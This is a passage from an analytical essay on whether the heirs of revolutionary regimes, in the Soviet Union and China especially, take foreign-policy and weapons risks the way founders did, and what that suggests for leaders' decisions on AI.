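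The bond between party and army has more often outlived the founders. Revolutionaries usually build a new army and put their own comrades in command. Even after those commanders retire, party cells and political officers remain in the ranks. Lachapelle and colleagues estimate that revolutionary regimes face coup attempts at a rate about 43 percent lower than other autocracies, after controlling for wealth, growth, population and oil. An heir with a loyal army can survive a foreign policy disaster that might bring down another dictator, so he is freer to take risks, but the army's loyalty doesn't make him want to take them.

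Revolutionary regimes tend to last longer than other autocracies, but this doesn't show that they keep taking risks, since a regime can also survive for seventy years by being careful. Levitsky and Way report that 71 percent of revolutionary regimes survived for at least thirty years, against 19 percent of other autocracies. That result depends partly on a few countries. When Lachapelle and colleagues controlled for the type of regime and left out Mexico, the Soviet Union, China and Vietnam, the estimated advantage shrank and was no longer significant at the 5 percent level. This is a harsh test, since it removes the four longest-lived cases.

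Levitsky and Way state that revolutionary governments are nearly twice as likely as others to be involved in war, which is the figure that bears most directly on risk. It is an average across revolutionary governments and doesn't separate founders from heirs. The data of Lachapelle and colleagues run from 1900 to 2015, but they concern regime survival, so we can't assume the war figure covers the same years.

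Early wars alone could produce an average like that. Levitsky and Way find that civil or foreign war followed seventeen of the twenty revolutions they studied. Suppose an ordinary government is at war in 5 percent of years, while a revolutionary government is at war in 25 percent of its first ten years and 5 percent of the next forty. The revolutionary government's fifty-year average is (10 × 25 + 40 × 5)/50 = 9 percent, or 1.8 times the ordinary rate. A ratio of nearly two could therefore arise even if the revolutionaries' heirs were no more warlike than other leaders. Such a ratio also includes wars that other countries started, as Iraq did against Iran in 1980.

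### The Soviet Union after Stalin

Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948 and approved North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950. He died in March 1953. By the end of July his successors had accepted an armistice in Korea and dropped Soviet claims to Turkish territory, and in 1955 they agreed to withdraw their troops from Austria. Stalin's death alone seems to have been enough to reduce Soviet risk-taking. The change happened too fast for a change of generation to explain it, and one of the successors, Vyacheslav Molotov, had been a Bolshevik since before the revolution.

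Khrushchev took some of the largest risks of the Cold War. He threatened the Western position in Berlin in 1958, and in 1962 he secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba. If he counts as an heir, the Cuban missile crisis is the best evidence that heirs can be as reckless as founders. But he had joined the Bolsheviks in 1918 and fought in the civil war, so he had at least some of the revolutionary experience that later leaders lacked.

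The other people involved don't divide clearly by generation either. Anastas Mikoyan, who had organized for the Bolsheviks in Baku during the revolution, was the main doubter in the Soviet leadership when Khrushchev proposed sending the missiles. Castro, also a founder, wrote to Khrushchev at the height of the crisis to urge a nuclear strike on the United States if it invaded Cuba. Khrushchev refused and withdrew the missiles. VanOrden's thesis, *The Foreign Policies of Revolutionary Leaders*, tests a theory that explains such leaders' decisions through identity and emotion. It finds strong support in the Iran-Iraq War and the Gulf War but only mixed support in the missile crisis and the Korean War.

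Brezhnev is a much clearer case, because he was ten years old in 1917. He and his colleagues removed Khrushchev in 1964, partly because they thought him erratic, and for most of the next fifteen years they avoided direct confrontations with the United States. In 1972 Brezhnev signed agreements limiting long-range missiles and missile defenses, and in 1975 he joined Western leaders in signing the Helsinki accords on European security. This period of détente is good evidence that risk-taking fades after the revolutionary generation.

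Brezhnev also used force to keep communist governments in place, sending troops into Czechoslovakia in 1968 and Afghanistan in 1979. Soviet leaders were reluctant to intervene in Afghanistan. In March 1979 they turned down a request for troops from the communist government in Kabul, and several of them warned that an intervention would wreck relations with the West. By December, Hafizullah Amin had killed and replaced the Afghan leader who made that request. Soviet leaders feared that Amin would turn to the Americans, and a small group around an ailing Brezhnev approved the invasion, expecting a short operation.

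None of the Soviet leaders who decided to invade Afghanistan had taken part in the revolution. They had inherited its enemies and an obligation to protect communist governments, which were enough to lead them into a disastrous war. Their mistake looks more like overconfidence than a love of risk. Mikhail Gorbachev, born in 1931, inherited the same obligation but gave it up when he withdrew from Afghanistan and, in 1989, let the communist governments of eastern Europe fall.

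It is also hard to tell how much of this came from the revolution. In the same decades, the United States fought in Vietnam and sent troops to the Dominican Republic to prevent a communist takeover. Russia has invaded Georgia and Ukraine since the Soviet collapse, under a government that doesn't claim to be continuing a revolution. Large countries with nervous leaders often use force against smaller neighbors. Soviet willingness to risk a direct clash with the United States seems to have faded after 1964, and that kind of risk matters most in a race between the United States and China.

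### Starting a weapons program and continuing one

At least four of the twenty regimes sought nuclear weapons: the Soviet Union, China, Yugoslavia and Iran. The revolutionary generation started all four programs. This is weak evidence that heirs are more cautious, because few of them had the chance to start one. The Soviet Union and China already had the bomb when their first clear heirs took over. In Yugoslavia, former Partisans continued the program after Tito's death in 1980 and ended it in 1987, before any heir held the top post.

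Mexico, Vietnam, Cuba, Algeria and Mozambique have all been governed by leaders who came after the revolutionary generation and inherited no nuclear weapons program. None of these leaders is known to have sought the bomb. Mexico led the negotiations for the 1967 treaty that banned nuclear weapons from Latin America. The Mexican president at the time, Gustavo Díaz Ordaz, was born in 1911, the year after the revolution began. But most of these countries would have struggled to build a bomb, and Mexico's revolutionaries had been pragmatic from early on. Levitsky and Way say that the revolutionaries lacked a shared ideology and dropped radical policies when it suited them.

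Continuing a nuclear weapons program is weaker evidence of a leader's attitude to risk than starting one. Suppose a leader values a bomb at 10 and puts the total burden of building it, in money, sanctions and danger, at 12. He would not start. But if the founder has already borne 8 of the 12, his heir can get a bomb worth 10 by bearing the remaining 4, so even a fairly cautious heir would finish it. Canceling the program might also anger the army and scientists and look like a betrayal of the founder. Kim Jong Il, for example, inherited his father's program, so his decision to keep it is weak evidence about his own attitude to risk.

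Expanding an arsenal is just as ambiguous. The Soviet Union had roughly 120 nuclear warheads when Stalin died and about 40,000 by 1986, so his successors built nearly all of them. But the United States had built more than 30,000 by the late 1960s without any revolutionary legacy.

Biological weapons are a better test. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them. Over the next few years, Brezhnev's government secretly built a huge new network of laboratories and factories to develop them, under the cover of a civilian organization called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet program dated from the 1920s, but Brezhnev greatly enlarged it when he could have used the treaty as a reason to stop. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969.

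This shows that a government run by a revolution's heirs can cheat on an arms control treaty, run dangerous research in secret and lie about an accident, but not that it did so because of the revolution. South Africa's apartheid government, which did not come to power through a revolution, also ran a secret program in the 1980s despite having ratified the treaty.

AI is too new for any founder of these regimes to have left a large program behind, so heirs who race to build it are doing something much closer to starting a weapons program than to continuing one. The nuclear record offers very little evidence on how heirs decide whether to start one.

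### How to test it

No published study seems to compare founders, heirs and other leaders directly. A useful one would code every leader of a revolutionary regime as a founder, an heir or a borderline case, and record the disputes and weapons programs each started. Comparing founders with heirs of the same regime would show whether risk-taking fades. Comparing heirs with the leaders of similar autocracies that had no revolution would show whether any of it remains. Both comparisons would have to account for military power, rivalries and how much control the leader had. Otherwise, the Soviet Union's behavior as a superpower would look like a revolutionary legacy.

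The study would also need to separate the effect of the leader's generation from that of the regime's age, since heirs always govern an older regime than the founders did. Deaths from natural causes can help, because their timing usually has nothing to do with policy. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken used them to study economic growth in *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005). But when Lenin, Ho Chi Minh, Mao, Tito and Khomeini died, other members of the revolutionary generation took over. Their deaths can show whether a particular founder mattered, but not what happens once the whole generation has gone.

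Mexico comes closest to a natural experiment. Under its fixed six-year terms, a president who had not fought in the revolution took office in 1946, a veteran of it in 1952 and another non-veteran in 1958. But Mexico sought little foreign conflict under any of them, so there is hardly any difference in risk-taking to explain.

The main obstacle is the small number of cases. Heirs who started disputes in 8 percent of years would start about six in the 76 clear heir-years before 2002, compared with about four at the ordinary leaders' rate of 5 percent. But even if heirs were no different from ordinary leaders, six or more disputes would occur by chance about 18 percent of the time. Detecting a difference of that size reliably (with 80 percent power at the 5 percent significance level) would take about 480 heir-years, assuming the years are independent and the ordinary rate is known. Extending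 the count to the end of 2026 gives only about 140.

Until there is more evidence, the best starting assumption is that an heir will behave like the leader of any other autocracy with similar power and enemies. There is some reason to expect more risk-taking where the founders' ideology and sense of siege are still strong, but no reliable estimate of how much more. The founders' higher rate of disputes should not be applied to heirs, because it was measured by comparing founders with a group that included heirs.

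## Does personal rule predict risk-taking better than a revolutionary past?

If other autocrats are the best guide to how an heir will behave, the prediction depends on which autocrats we compare the heir with. Hu Jintao and Kim Jong Il both inherited revolutionary regimes. Hu shared power with a committee of senior party leaders and stepped down as party leader after ten years, whereas nobody in North Korea could overrule Kim. Some political scientists think such differences in personal power explain much of what looks like the legacy of a revolution.

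### Measuring personal rule

A personalist dictatorship is a regime in which no party, army or other body can check or remove the ruler. Jessica Weeks identifies such regimes with eight yes-or-no questions, based on data that Barbara Geddes collected on authoritarian governments. Way and Weeks (2012), in *Making it Personal*, list them:

- Does access to high office depend on the leader's personal favor?
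- Do specialists on the country regard the politburo, or its equivalent, as a rubber stamp?
- Does the leader personally control the security forces?
- If there is a ruling party, does the leader choose most members of its top body?
- Did the first leader's successor, or does the heir apparent, come from the same family, clan, tribe or minority ethnic group as the first leader?
- Has the leader seriously disrupted the military hierarchy, or created new forces loyal to him personally?
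- Has the regime killed, jailed or exiled officers who dissented or who came from other regions, tribes, religions or ethnic groups?
- If the leader came from the military, has he shut the officer corps out of most decisions?

Weeks calculates the share of applicable questions answered yes and counts a regime as personalist if that share is above about one half. A regime with three yeses out of eight therefore gets the same label as one with none, and changing a single answer can reclassify a borderline regime.

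By this measure, Stalin and Mao were personalist rulers, while Khrushchev and Jiang Zemin were not. Personalism can therefore change within a regime while its revolutionary origins stay the same. Experts can disagree about the label. Geddes herself classifies Stalin's and Mao's regimes as single-party, because she gives more weight to the overall structure of the state. Way and Weeks don't code Iran as personalist even under Ayatollah Khomeini, though they accept that many scholars would.

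None of the eight questions concerns foreign policy. An index that counted aggression as a sign of personal rule would predict aggression automatically.

### Revolution and personal rule together

Colgan and Weeks asked why some revolutions lead to international conflict and others don't. They studied directed pairs of states from 1946 to 2000, in which one state is the possible initiator of a dispute and the other is the possible target. India and China, for example, form two pairs in each year. This design let them connect each dispute with the government that started it.

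Their example concerns two strong neighbors.

| Government of the possible initiator | Yearly chance of starting a dispute | Multiple of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| No revolution, not personalist | 4.8 percent | 1 |
| Revolution, not personalist | 8.2 percent | 1.7 |
| Revolution and personalist | About 13 percent | 2.8 |

Strong neighbors clash much more often than most pairs of states, so the multiples are more useful than the percentages. A revolution without personal rule multiplies the risk by 1.7, and personal rule multiplies it by a further 1.6. In this example the two matter about equally, and a country that has had a revolution seems more aggressive even under collective leadership. None of the three figures covers personal rule without a revolution, but Way and Weeks cite several earlier studies in which personalist regimes in general were involved in more conflicts.

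Colgan and Weeks think personal rule makes a revolution more dangerous because it weakens constraints and lengthens tenure. A founder has reason to hold back when a party or army can punish him for a failed adventure, but a personalist ruler has much less to fear. He also stays longer, since nobody can replace him. Founders lasted an average of 13.2 years under personalist rule and 8.0 years without it.

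A leader who stays in office longer has more years in which to start disputes, even if long tenure doesn't make him bolder. *How Prior Military Experience Influences The Future Militarized Behavior Of Leaders* (Horowitz and Stam, 2012) found practically no relation between a leader's time in office and his chance of starting a dispute in a given year. At the rates in the example, a personalist founder would start about 1.8 disputes with his neighbor over 13.2 years (13.2 × 0.134), and a founder with colleagues who could restrain him would start about 0.7 over 8 years (8.0 × 0.082). Constraints and tenure contribute almost equally to this 2.7-fold difference, because the personalist founder's yearly rate and time in office are both roughly 65 percent higher. The calculation is rough, since it applies average tenures to a single hypothetical pair of states.

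Colgan and Weeks also report that personalist regimes started 71 percent of the disputes that followed revolutions. Revolutions often end in personal rule, so personalist regimes would have started many of these disputes even if their rate were no higher than that of other regimes. For example, if they made up 60 percent of the post-revolutionary years and started disputes at 1.64 times the rate of the others, they would account for 71 percent of the disputes.

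Revolutions often end in personal rule, so it is also a little misleading to treat the two as rival explanations. A founder who has destroyed the old army and parliament can more easily build a state around himself, so part of a revolution's effect on conflict comes through personal rule. The comparison is simpler for heirs. Colgan's coding treats only founders as revolutionary, so heirs do not belong in the lower two rows of the table, but Weeks's questions apply to heirs in the same way as to founders.

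### Personal rule and the bomb

Earlier studies concluded that a country's form of government made little difference to whether it sought nuclear weapons. Way and Weeks point out that most of those studies compared democracies with all dictatorships combined. They separated personalist regimes from other dictatorships and tested the question again with data from 1946 to 2009.

They expected personalist rulers to want the bomb more than other leaders do. Such a ruler fears his own generals, so he often weakens the army that should protect him from foreign enemies. Saddam Hussein restricted communication even among senior officers, which made basic training maneuvers almost impossible. A nuclear program offers protection with less danger of a coup, because it gives the new military power to scientists. A personalist ruler also has fewer people around him who can object to the cost. North Korea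 spent large sums on its nuclear program in the 1990s while many of its people were starving.

Way and Weeks used two datasets that differ on which countries sought nuclear weapons and when. Personalist regimes pursued them in 5.4 percent of their years in one dataset and 7 percent in the other, compared with 2.7 and 2.1 percent for all other regimes. The odds of pursuit were about five or six times as high under personalist rule in models that controlled for neighbors, military and industrial resources, and income, and that excluded the smallest economies.

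The effect looks smaller for starting a program. In the simplest version of that test, a personalist regime was about 2.5 times as likely as another regime to start one in a given year. The two datasets contain only 17 and 15 starts, and some versions of the result are significant only at the 10 percent level. If the effect on starts is smaller, part of the larger figure may come from personalist regimes that kept trying for decades without success, as Libya did from 1970 to 2003. But the association held when Way and Weeks removed Libya, Iraq, Iran or North Korea.

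Way and Weeks did not control for rebel experience, but Fuhrmann and Horowitz ran one model that included both rebel experience and personalism. Adding personalism lowered the rebel coefficient only slightly, from 2.09 in their full model to 1.98. The coefficient for personalism was 1.05, significant only at the 10 percent level. The odds ratios are about 7.2 for a rebel past and 2.9 for personal rule.

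Suppose a leader with neither characteristic has a 1 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year. The two odds ratios then give the following probabilities.

| | No rebel past | Rebel past |
|---|---|---|
| Not personalist | 1 percent | 7 percent |
| Personalist | 3 percent | 17 percent |

The two estimates are too imprecise to show that a rebel past is the better predictor. The 95 percent confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.9 to 9 for personal rule and from about 2.6 to 20 for a rebel past. If the true effects were equal and the errors in the estimates were independent, the estimates would still differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time.

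Comparing the coefficients at all is also problematic. Way and Weeks warn against controlling for a consequence of the thing under study. In their example, better-educated people earn more partly because they get better jobs, so comparing only people with the same job hides some of the effect of education. Fuhrmann and Horowitz's model controls for alliances, trade and membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, all of which a dictator's style of rule may affect. The model could therefore misstate the full effect of personal rule. It could also understate the effect of a rebel past, since some rebels go on to create personalist dictatorships.

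In the model, personal rule doesn't explain away the rebel result. Fuhrmann and Horowitz also found the rebel effect when they looked only at non-personalist regimes. This fits the cases of David Ben-Gurion, Pierre Mendès France and Lal Bahadur Shastri, all former rebels who pursued the bomb in democracies.

The opposite combination, a personalist ruler who was never a rebel, is much rarer among leaders who pursued nuclear weapons. Stalin, Mao, Saddam Hussein and Muammar Qaddafi were personalist rulers who pursued them, but all four were also former rebels. Kim Jong Il is the clearest case of the combination, and he inherited his program. There is therefore little evidence on the effect of personal rule by itself, and this gap matters because the personalist rulers who now matter for AI were never rebels.

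In a 2015 post for policymakers, Fuhrmann and Horowitz describe rebel experience as one key factor among several. That seems right for the period they studied. But today's leaders hardly vary in rebel experience, while they vary a great deal in their degree of personal rule. Personal rule is therefore more useful for telling them apart, even if it is the weaker predictor.

### Soldiers who never fought

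Military service is another marker that applies to people who never rebelled. Horowitz and Stam used their database of leaders' lives to study which leaders started militarized disputes up to 2001. They expected leaders who had served without seeing combat to be the most dangerous. They reasoned that service makes people familiar with force and inclined to see it as a solution, while combat also teaches them the harm it does.

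The results mostly support this. Compared with having no military background, service without combat raised the probability of starting a dispute by 55 percent, while combat experience made no significant difference. A rebel past raised it by 58 percent, far less than the sixfold increase for nuclear weapons. In the model, the yearly chance of a dispute is about 12 percent for a leader who never served, 13 percent for one with combat experience, 17 percent for a former rebel and 18 percent for one who served without combat. It is 24 percent for a leader with both a rebel past and service without combat.

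The effect of a leader's military service depends heavily on the type of regime. In a version of the model that treats severe autocracies separately, service without combat added about 15 percentage points to the yearly risk in those countries. Elsewhere it added about 1 point, which could easily be chance. Combat experience added about 8 points in severe autocracies and nothing elsewhere. Horowitz and Stam suggest that democracies filter out the most aggressive veterans before they reach office, while brutal regimes may promote them. The effect of a rebel past did not differ significantly between the two kinds of country.

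Xi Jinping probably counts as having served in the military without seeing combat. From 1979 to 1982 he was a uniformed secretary to Geng Biao, a senior official on China's Central Military Commission. Three years in an office probably did not shape him as a longer military career would have, but both fall in the same category in the coding. Mojtaba Khamenei's service in the war with Iraq would probably count as combat, because Horowitz and Stam include anyone sent to a combat zone where enemy action could have killed them. Donald Trump never served in the military.

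A combined risk index like the one in *Why Leaders Fight* (2015) makes better use of the evidence than a single marker, since a leader who was never a rebel can still score high on other grounds. But an index with weights based on past disputes will fit those disputes well, so a fairer test would be to score leaders who took office after the data end and see which of them start conflicts.

A background that makes a leader more likely to take one risk may make him less likely to take another. Matsuura and colleagues found that leaders educated in Western nuclear powers were more likely to seek nuclear weapons, but these leaders were less likely to seek chemical or biological weapons. If studying there simply made people bolder, or better at running large projects, they should have been more likely to seek all three kinds of weapon.

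Matsuura and colleagues think the students absorbed a Western taboo against chemical and biological weapons, though their statistics can't confirm what the students learned. The contrast still makes it harder to treat the pursuit of nuclear weapons as a sign of a general appetite for risk that would also show up in AI policy. A leader's idea of what AI is for might matter as much as his willingness to take risks.

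### Could it be luck?

Skeptics can reply that leaders get too much credit and blame. Wars and recessions come in clusters, so some presidents will look reckless or incompetent just because of when they held office. To test for this, Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, measure how much of the variation in an outcome such as economic growth lines up with who was in office. Then they shuffle the order of each country's leaders, keeping every term at its real length, and measure again. If the real terms fit the outcome no better than the shuffled ones, there is no evidence that the leaders made a difference.

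The method is strict because it accounts for good and bad periods that would have happened whoever was in office. When Berry and Fowler randomly shuffled the terms of American mayors, the shuffled terms still seemed to explain 61 percent of the variation in local employment.

The test for national leaders covered economic growth from 1876 to 2010, not war or weapons. The P-value in the table is the share of 1,000 shuffles of the leaders' terms that fit the data better than the real terms did.

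| Countries | Variation matched by real terms | Average for shuffled terms | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27.5 percent | 24.4 percent | 0.003 |
| Always autocratic | 17.6 percent | 14.9 percent | 0.053 |
| Changed between autocracy and democracy | 27.8 percent | 24.0 percent | 0.006 |
| Always democratic | 38.9 percent | 39.1 percent | 0.506 |

The gaps look small, partly because a shuffled term often overlaps with a real one and picks up some of that leader's true effect. Allowing for this overlap, Berry and Fowler estimate that differences between leaders explain about 24 percent of the variation in growth within countries. Leaders therefore seem to affect growth, though there is no sign of this in stable democracies.

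This pattern fits the idea that institutions limit what an individual can do. It could also arise if democracies choose leaders of similar ability, in which case a very different kind of leader might still have a large effect. The test also can't rule out small effects. Berry and Fowler acknowledge that William Easterly and Steven Pennings, using another method, found that leaders' effects on growth were at least as large in democracies.

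Growth is also a poor stand-in for war, because a president has much more direct control over air strikes than over the economy. Militarized disputes are probably common enough for the shuffling test to work on them, but nuclear programs, with only 41 leaders in Fuhrmann and Horowitz's data, probably aren't. Fuhrmann and Horowitz tried something similar by reassigning rebel pasts at random 10,000 times, and report that their result held up.

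Berry and Fowler applied the same test to business and found little evidence that chief executives influence their companies' performance, measured by financial outcomes such as profits, debt and investment. Delaying the training of a model for six weeks is more like ordering an air strike than raising a company's return on assets, because one person can simply decide to do it. The finding is therefore limited evidence that executives' character matters less to the pace of AI than people assume, even though companies make most of the decisions that set that pace.

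### The United States

Weeks codes every democracy as non-personalist, so the United States gets the same value every year, whoever is president. That made sense for the period the studies cover. Since January 2025, it has become less clear how informative the label is, because several measures suggest that constraints on the president have weakened.

Bright Line Watch, a group of American political scientists, regularly asks several hundred colleagues to rate the country's democracy from 0 to 100. The average fell from 67 after the November 2024 election to 55 in February 2025. In March 2026 the V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research group that rates countries every year, moved the United States from liberal democracy to the weaker category of electoral democracy, and reported that Congress was checking the president much less than before. Neither measure puts the United States among the dictatorships.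 Both rely on expert opinion, and political scientists may judge Trump more harshly than the public does.

Courts still constrain the president. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law Trump had used to impose sweeping tariffs did not allow them. Congress has constrained presidents less on the use of force. Trump went to war with Iran that same month without first getting authorization from Congress, much as Bill Clinton had done over Kosovo and Barack Obama over Libya.

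Dropping the rule and applying Weeks's eight questions to the United States would not help much. Every president appoints people he favors to high office, dominates his cabinet and commands the armed forces, and most have a large say in who runs their party. A strict coder could answer yes to those four questions. The question about leaders from the military doesn't apply to Trump, so he would score four out of seven, which is above the cut-off. But the same coder might give Franklin Roosevelt the same score. The questions are useful for comparing governments that nobody can vote out or take to court, and they mean something different where people can do both.

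The remaining three questions cover the harsher practices of personal rule, and the answers for the United States are still no. Trump has dismissed senior officers, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in February 2025, but the question about officers covers only those killed, imprisoned or exiled. He has not replaced the regular military hierarchy with forces of his own, and his vice president is not a relative.

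The non-personalist label is therefore still a useful guide to whether anyone can punish or remove the president, but much less so to how freely he can act on a particular issue. Even democratic leaders have had fairly wide discretion over nuclear programs, and AI policy is beginning to look similar. A decision like the Commerce Department's June 2026 order against Anthropic's models would hardly affect yearly democracy ratings.

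The United States still differs most from a personalist dictatorship in how long its leader can stay in power. Roughly half of the extra conflict under personalist founders in Colgan and Weeks's example comes from their longer time in power. The Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice, so Trump's time in office should end in January 2029 after eight years in all, the same as the average for founders who did not rule alone.

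## Does China's party-state still take revolutionary risks?

Xi Jinping faces no such deadline. In 2018 China's legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency, and by November 2026 Xi had led the Communist Party for 14 years, slightly longer than the average personalist founder in Colgan and Weeks's data. Of the leaders who inherited a revolutionary regime, he matters most for AI. China's use of force since 1949 and its more recent decisions about AI are the best evidence on whether his government still takes risks as the founders did.

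### Wars and clashes since 1949

In October 1950, a year after taking power, Mao Zedong sent his army into Korea to fight the United States, which had nuclear weapons when China had none. M. Taylor Fravel (2008), in *Power Shifts and Escalation*, counts 16 further occasions up to 2005 when China used force over disputed territory. He includes occupations, blockades, raids, clashes and wars, but not small fights between border guards. The table groups his cases by leader and adds the conflicts that were not about territory.

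| Leader | Force in territorial disputes | Other conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Mao Zedong, 1949–76 | Taiwan's coastal islands, 1950–54, 1954, 1955 and 1958; Indian border, 1959–61, 1962 and 1967; Soviet border, 1969; Paracel Islands, 1974 | Korea, 1950–53; support troops in North Vietnam, 1965–69 |
| Deng Xiaoping, 1978–92 | Vietnamese border, 1980, 1981 and 1984; Indian border, 1986; Spratly Islands, 1988 | Vietnam, 1979 |
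| Jiang Zemin, 1992–2002 | Spratly Islands, 1994; missile tests near Taiwan, 1995–96 | None |
| Hu Jintao, 2002–05 (end of the data) | None | None |

Mao and Deng each used force in these disputes about once every three years. In the 13 years after 1992, China did so twice. At that earlier rate, we would expect about four cases, but two or fewer would occur by chance about a fifth of the time. This list alone is therefore weak evidence of a change.

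Deng joined the party in the 1920s and served as a political commissar in the civil war, so a leader from the revolution's founding generation started the war when China invaded Vietnam in February 1979. About 200,000 Chinese soldiers crossed the border with another 400,000 in support, according to History News Network's *What China's Last Major War Tells Us About How it Will Fight*. Vietnam had recently invaded Cambodia and allied itself with the Soviet Union. China also had to deploy more than 1.5 million troops near the Soviet border because it could not have fought both countries at once, according to an account from the Hoover Institution.

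The plan had started much smaller. Xiaoming Zhang's *Deng Xiaoping and China's Decision to go to War with Vietnam* (2010) describes how the General Staff met in September 1978 to consider an attack on a single Vietnamese regiment. By late November it was planning to destroy one or two divisions in three to five days. Deng then won a power struggle inside the party, and nobody was willing to challenge him. Zhang finds that senior leaders never seriously debated the war, though they had done so over Korea.

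The invasion came thirty years after the revolution, so revolutionary upheaval can hardly explain it. Deng's character might explain it, and so might the lack of anyone to stop him. He did take some precautions, including first establishing normal relations with the United States.

China has not fought a full-scale war since, but it has arguably used force twice under Xi. In June 2020 a brawl on the Indian border killed 20 Indian soldiers and at least four Chinese, after both sides had moved thousands of troops into the area. In August 2022 China fired missiles over Taiwan during military exercises. Fravel counts the 1995–96 missile tests as a borderline use of force because they effectively blockaded two ports, so the 2022 exercises arguably count too. Two cases in 14 years would be less than half the founders' rate, and neither was anywhere near the scale of the Korean War.

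Broader data on militarized disputes show a similar decline, though they end earlier. Before 1990 China was the most dispute-prone major power after the United States. In the early 1990s its average fell to 0.3 disputes a year, the lowest of any major power, as Alastair Iain Johnston reports in *China's Militarized Interstate Dispute Behaviour 1949–1992* (1998). Johnston warns against reading much into so few cases and points out that being in many disputes is different from starting them. Once in a dispute, however, China tended to reach a higher level of hostility than other states.

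### Territory, power and unrest at home

Fravel argues that China usually fights when it thinks it is losing a dispute. He defines a state's bargaining power by how much of the contested land it holds and how well it can project force over the rest. In 1954 the United States was sending fighter aircraft to Taiwan and discussing a defense treaty with it. Mao told the Politburo in July that China needed a way to prevent the treaty, and in September Chinese artillery began shelling Jinmen, a Taiwan-held island just off the mainland. The United States and Taiwan still signed the treaty that December.

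Two later cases follow the same pattern. China ambushed Soviet border guards in 1969, after the Soviet Union had doubled its infantry divisions in the region. It took the rest of the Paracels in 1974, after the Philippines and South Vietnam had occupied 11 islands and reefs in the nearby Spratlys. Fravel concedes that his theory can't explain the three assaults on Vietnamese hilltops in the 1980s, which were meant to keep up pressure on a Soviet ally. He also concedes that the evidence on the 1994 occupation is too thin to show whether the theory explains it.

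If Fravel is right, a government with no revolutionary past might have fought at many of the same moments. But his theory is better at explaining when China used force than why its leaders accepted such large risks. The Soviet Union had far more nuclear weapons than China in 1969, and a more cautious government might have answered the Soviet buildup with protests and fortifications. Fravel mostly compares China with itself, so he can't show what another government would have done in its place.

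*Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation* (2005), an earlier article by Fravel, finds that when China's government faced trouble at home, it more often compromised with its neighbors than started conflicts with them. This goes against another common theory, that leaders start conflicts abroad to distract people from such trouble. Between 1960 and 1963, after a revolt in Tibet and during and after the famine caused by the Great Leap Forward, Mao's government reached border agreements with Burma, Nepal, North Korea, Mongolia, Pakistan and Afghanistan. It needed its neighbors' cooperation to control its own frontier regions. China has settled 17 of its 23 territorial disputes, usually accepting less than half of the contested land.

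The revolutionary explanation doesn't easily account for these compromises either, since Mao, the founder who took China into the Korean War, also made six deals in four years. Fravel finds perhaps one clear case in which radical politics at home led to belligerence over territory, the shelling of Jinmen in 1958, which helped Mao mobilize people for the Great Leap Forward.

Johnston is more open to a revolutionary explanation for the Korean War. The political scientist Stephen Walt treated China as a revolutionary state that other countries dragged into the war. Johnston thinks newer Chinese sources cast doubt on whether China was dragged in, which makes it harder to dismiss the idea that revolution pushes states toward war.

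The most useful comparison for the founders' heirs is a case where China's position weakened under them. In September 2012 the Japanese government bought three of the Senkaku Islands, which China claims but Japan controls. *Explaining China's Escalation over the Senkaku (Diaoyu) Islands* (Fravel 2016) shows that China escalated to counter this challenge to its weak position. But it relied on patrols and did not shell or seize anything. Ketian Zhang (2019) finds a similar shift in the South China Sea. China used military coercion there in the 1990s and none from 2000 to 2006. Since 2007 it has mostly used nonmilitary pressure, even though its navy is now much stronger.

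This fits the idea that the founders' appetite for risk has faded. But Hu and Xi also had a large coast guard and a great deal of trade to use as leverage. Mao had neither, and he might also have sent patrol ships if he'd had enough of them.

### The revolutionary's son

Xi was born too late to be a rebel, but his father, Xi Zhongxun, would easily qualify as one. At 14, he and a friend tried to poison a school administrator. They made several teachers ill instead and went to prison. At 18, he led a failed mutiny inside a warlord's army. Joseph Torigian's 2025 biography, *The Party's Interests Come First*, traces his rise to the top ranks of the party and the party's repeated persecution of him.

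Xi Zhongxun lost his post as vice-premier in 1962, when Mao's government treated a book about one of Xi's dead comrades as an attempt to rewrite party history. He did not return to work until 1978. During the Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign against supposed enemies inside the party, Red Guards kidnapped and beat him, and persecution drove one of his daughters to her death. Torigian says in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Joseph Torigian* (2025) that when Xi Zhongxun saw Xi Jinping again in 1972, he could not tell his two sons apart.

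Xi Jinping was also locked up for a time. In 1969, at 15, he became one of about 17 million "sent-down youth," young people from the cities whom the party sent to work in the countryside. He spent almost seven years in a poor village in Shaanxi.

Torigian has good evidence about loyalty to the party. Party members of Xi Zhongxun's generation saw suffering as "forging," a process that hardened a person's will and proved his faith. Torigian suggests that Xi Jinping asked why he would abandon a party for which his father had sacrificed so much, rather than why he should stay loyal to one that had hurt his father. Xi Zhongxun also thought Jinping had more "mettle" than his other children.

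None of this measures willingness to gamble. Someone who lived through the Cultural Revolution might come to value toughness, or might come to dread disorder and plan everything carefully. Torigian says that some people from similar families lost their illusions and left to make money or study abroad, while others chose to climb the party's ranks. Rana Mitter (2025), in *Sins of the Father*, thinks the failure of Xi's father to balance reform with loyalty left a lasting mark on him. That is plausible, but we can't infer from it what Xi would risk over Taiwan or AI.

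Torigian says he did not intend the book as a Freudian analysis of Xi. The evidence also comes from people with reasons to shape it. The party closely controls the details of Xi's life, as The Diplomat's *The Central Contradiction That Plagued Xi Jinping’s Father* (2025) points out, and both his admirers and his critics use his father's story against each other. The biography supports the claim that Xi is devoted to the party and can endure hardship, but any claim about how he weighs risks is still guesswork.

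### "Self-revolution" and "struggle"

Xi talks about revolution far more than Hu did. In November 2021 the party adopted a resolution on its own history, its third in a century, following one under Mao and one under Deng. Its ten lessons from the party's past include "daring to struggle" and "self-revolution." The official English version translates these more mildly, as "standing up for ourselves" and "self-reform."

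Xi presents self-revolution as the party's answer to the old question of how a ruling group can avoid the decay that brought down China's dynasties. In practice it means disciplining party officials by investigating them, punishing corruption and demanding loyalty. It has no obvious bearing on whether China would start a war or skip safety tests on an AI model.

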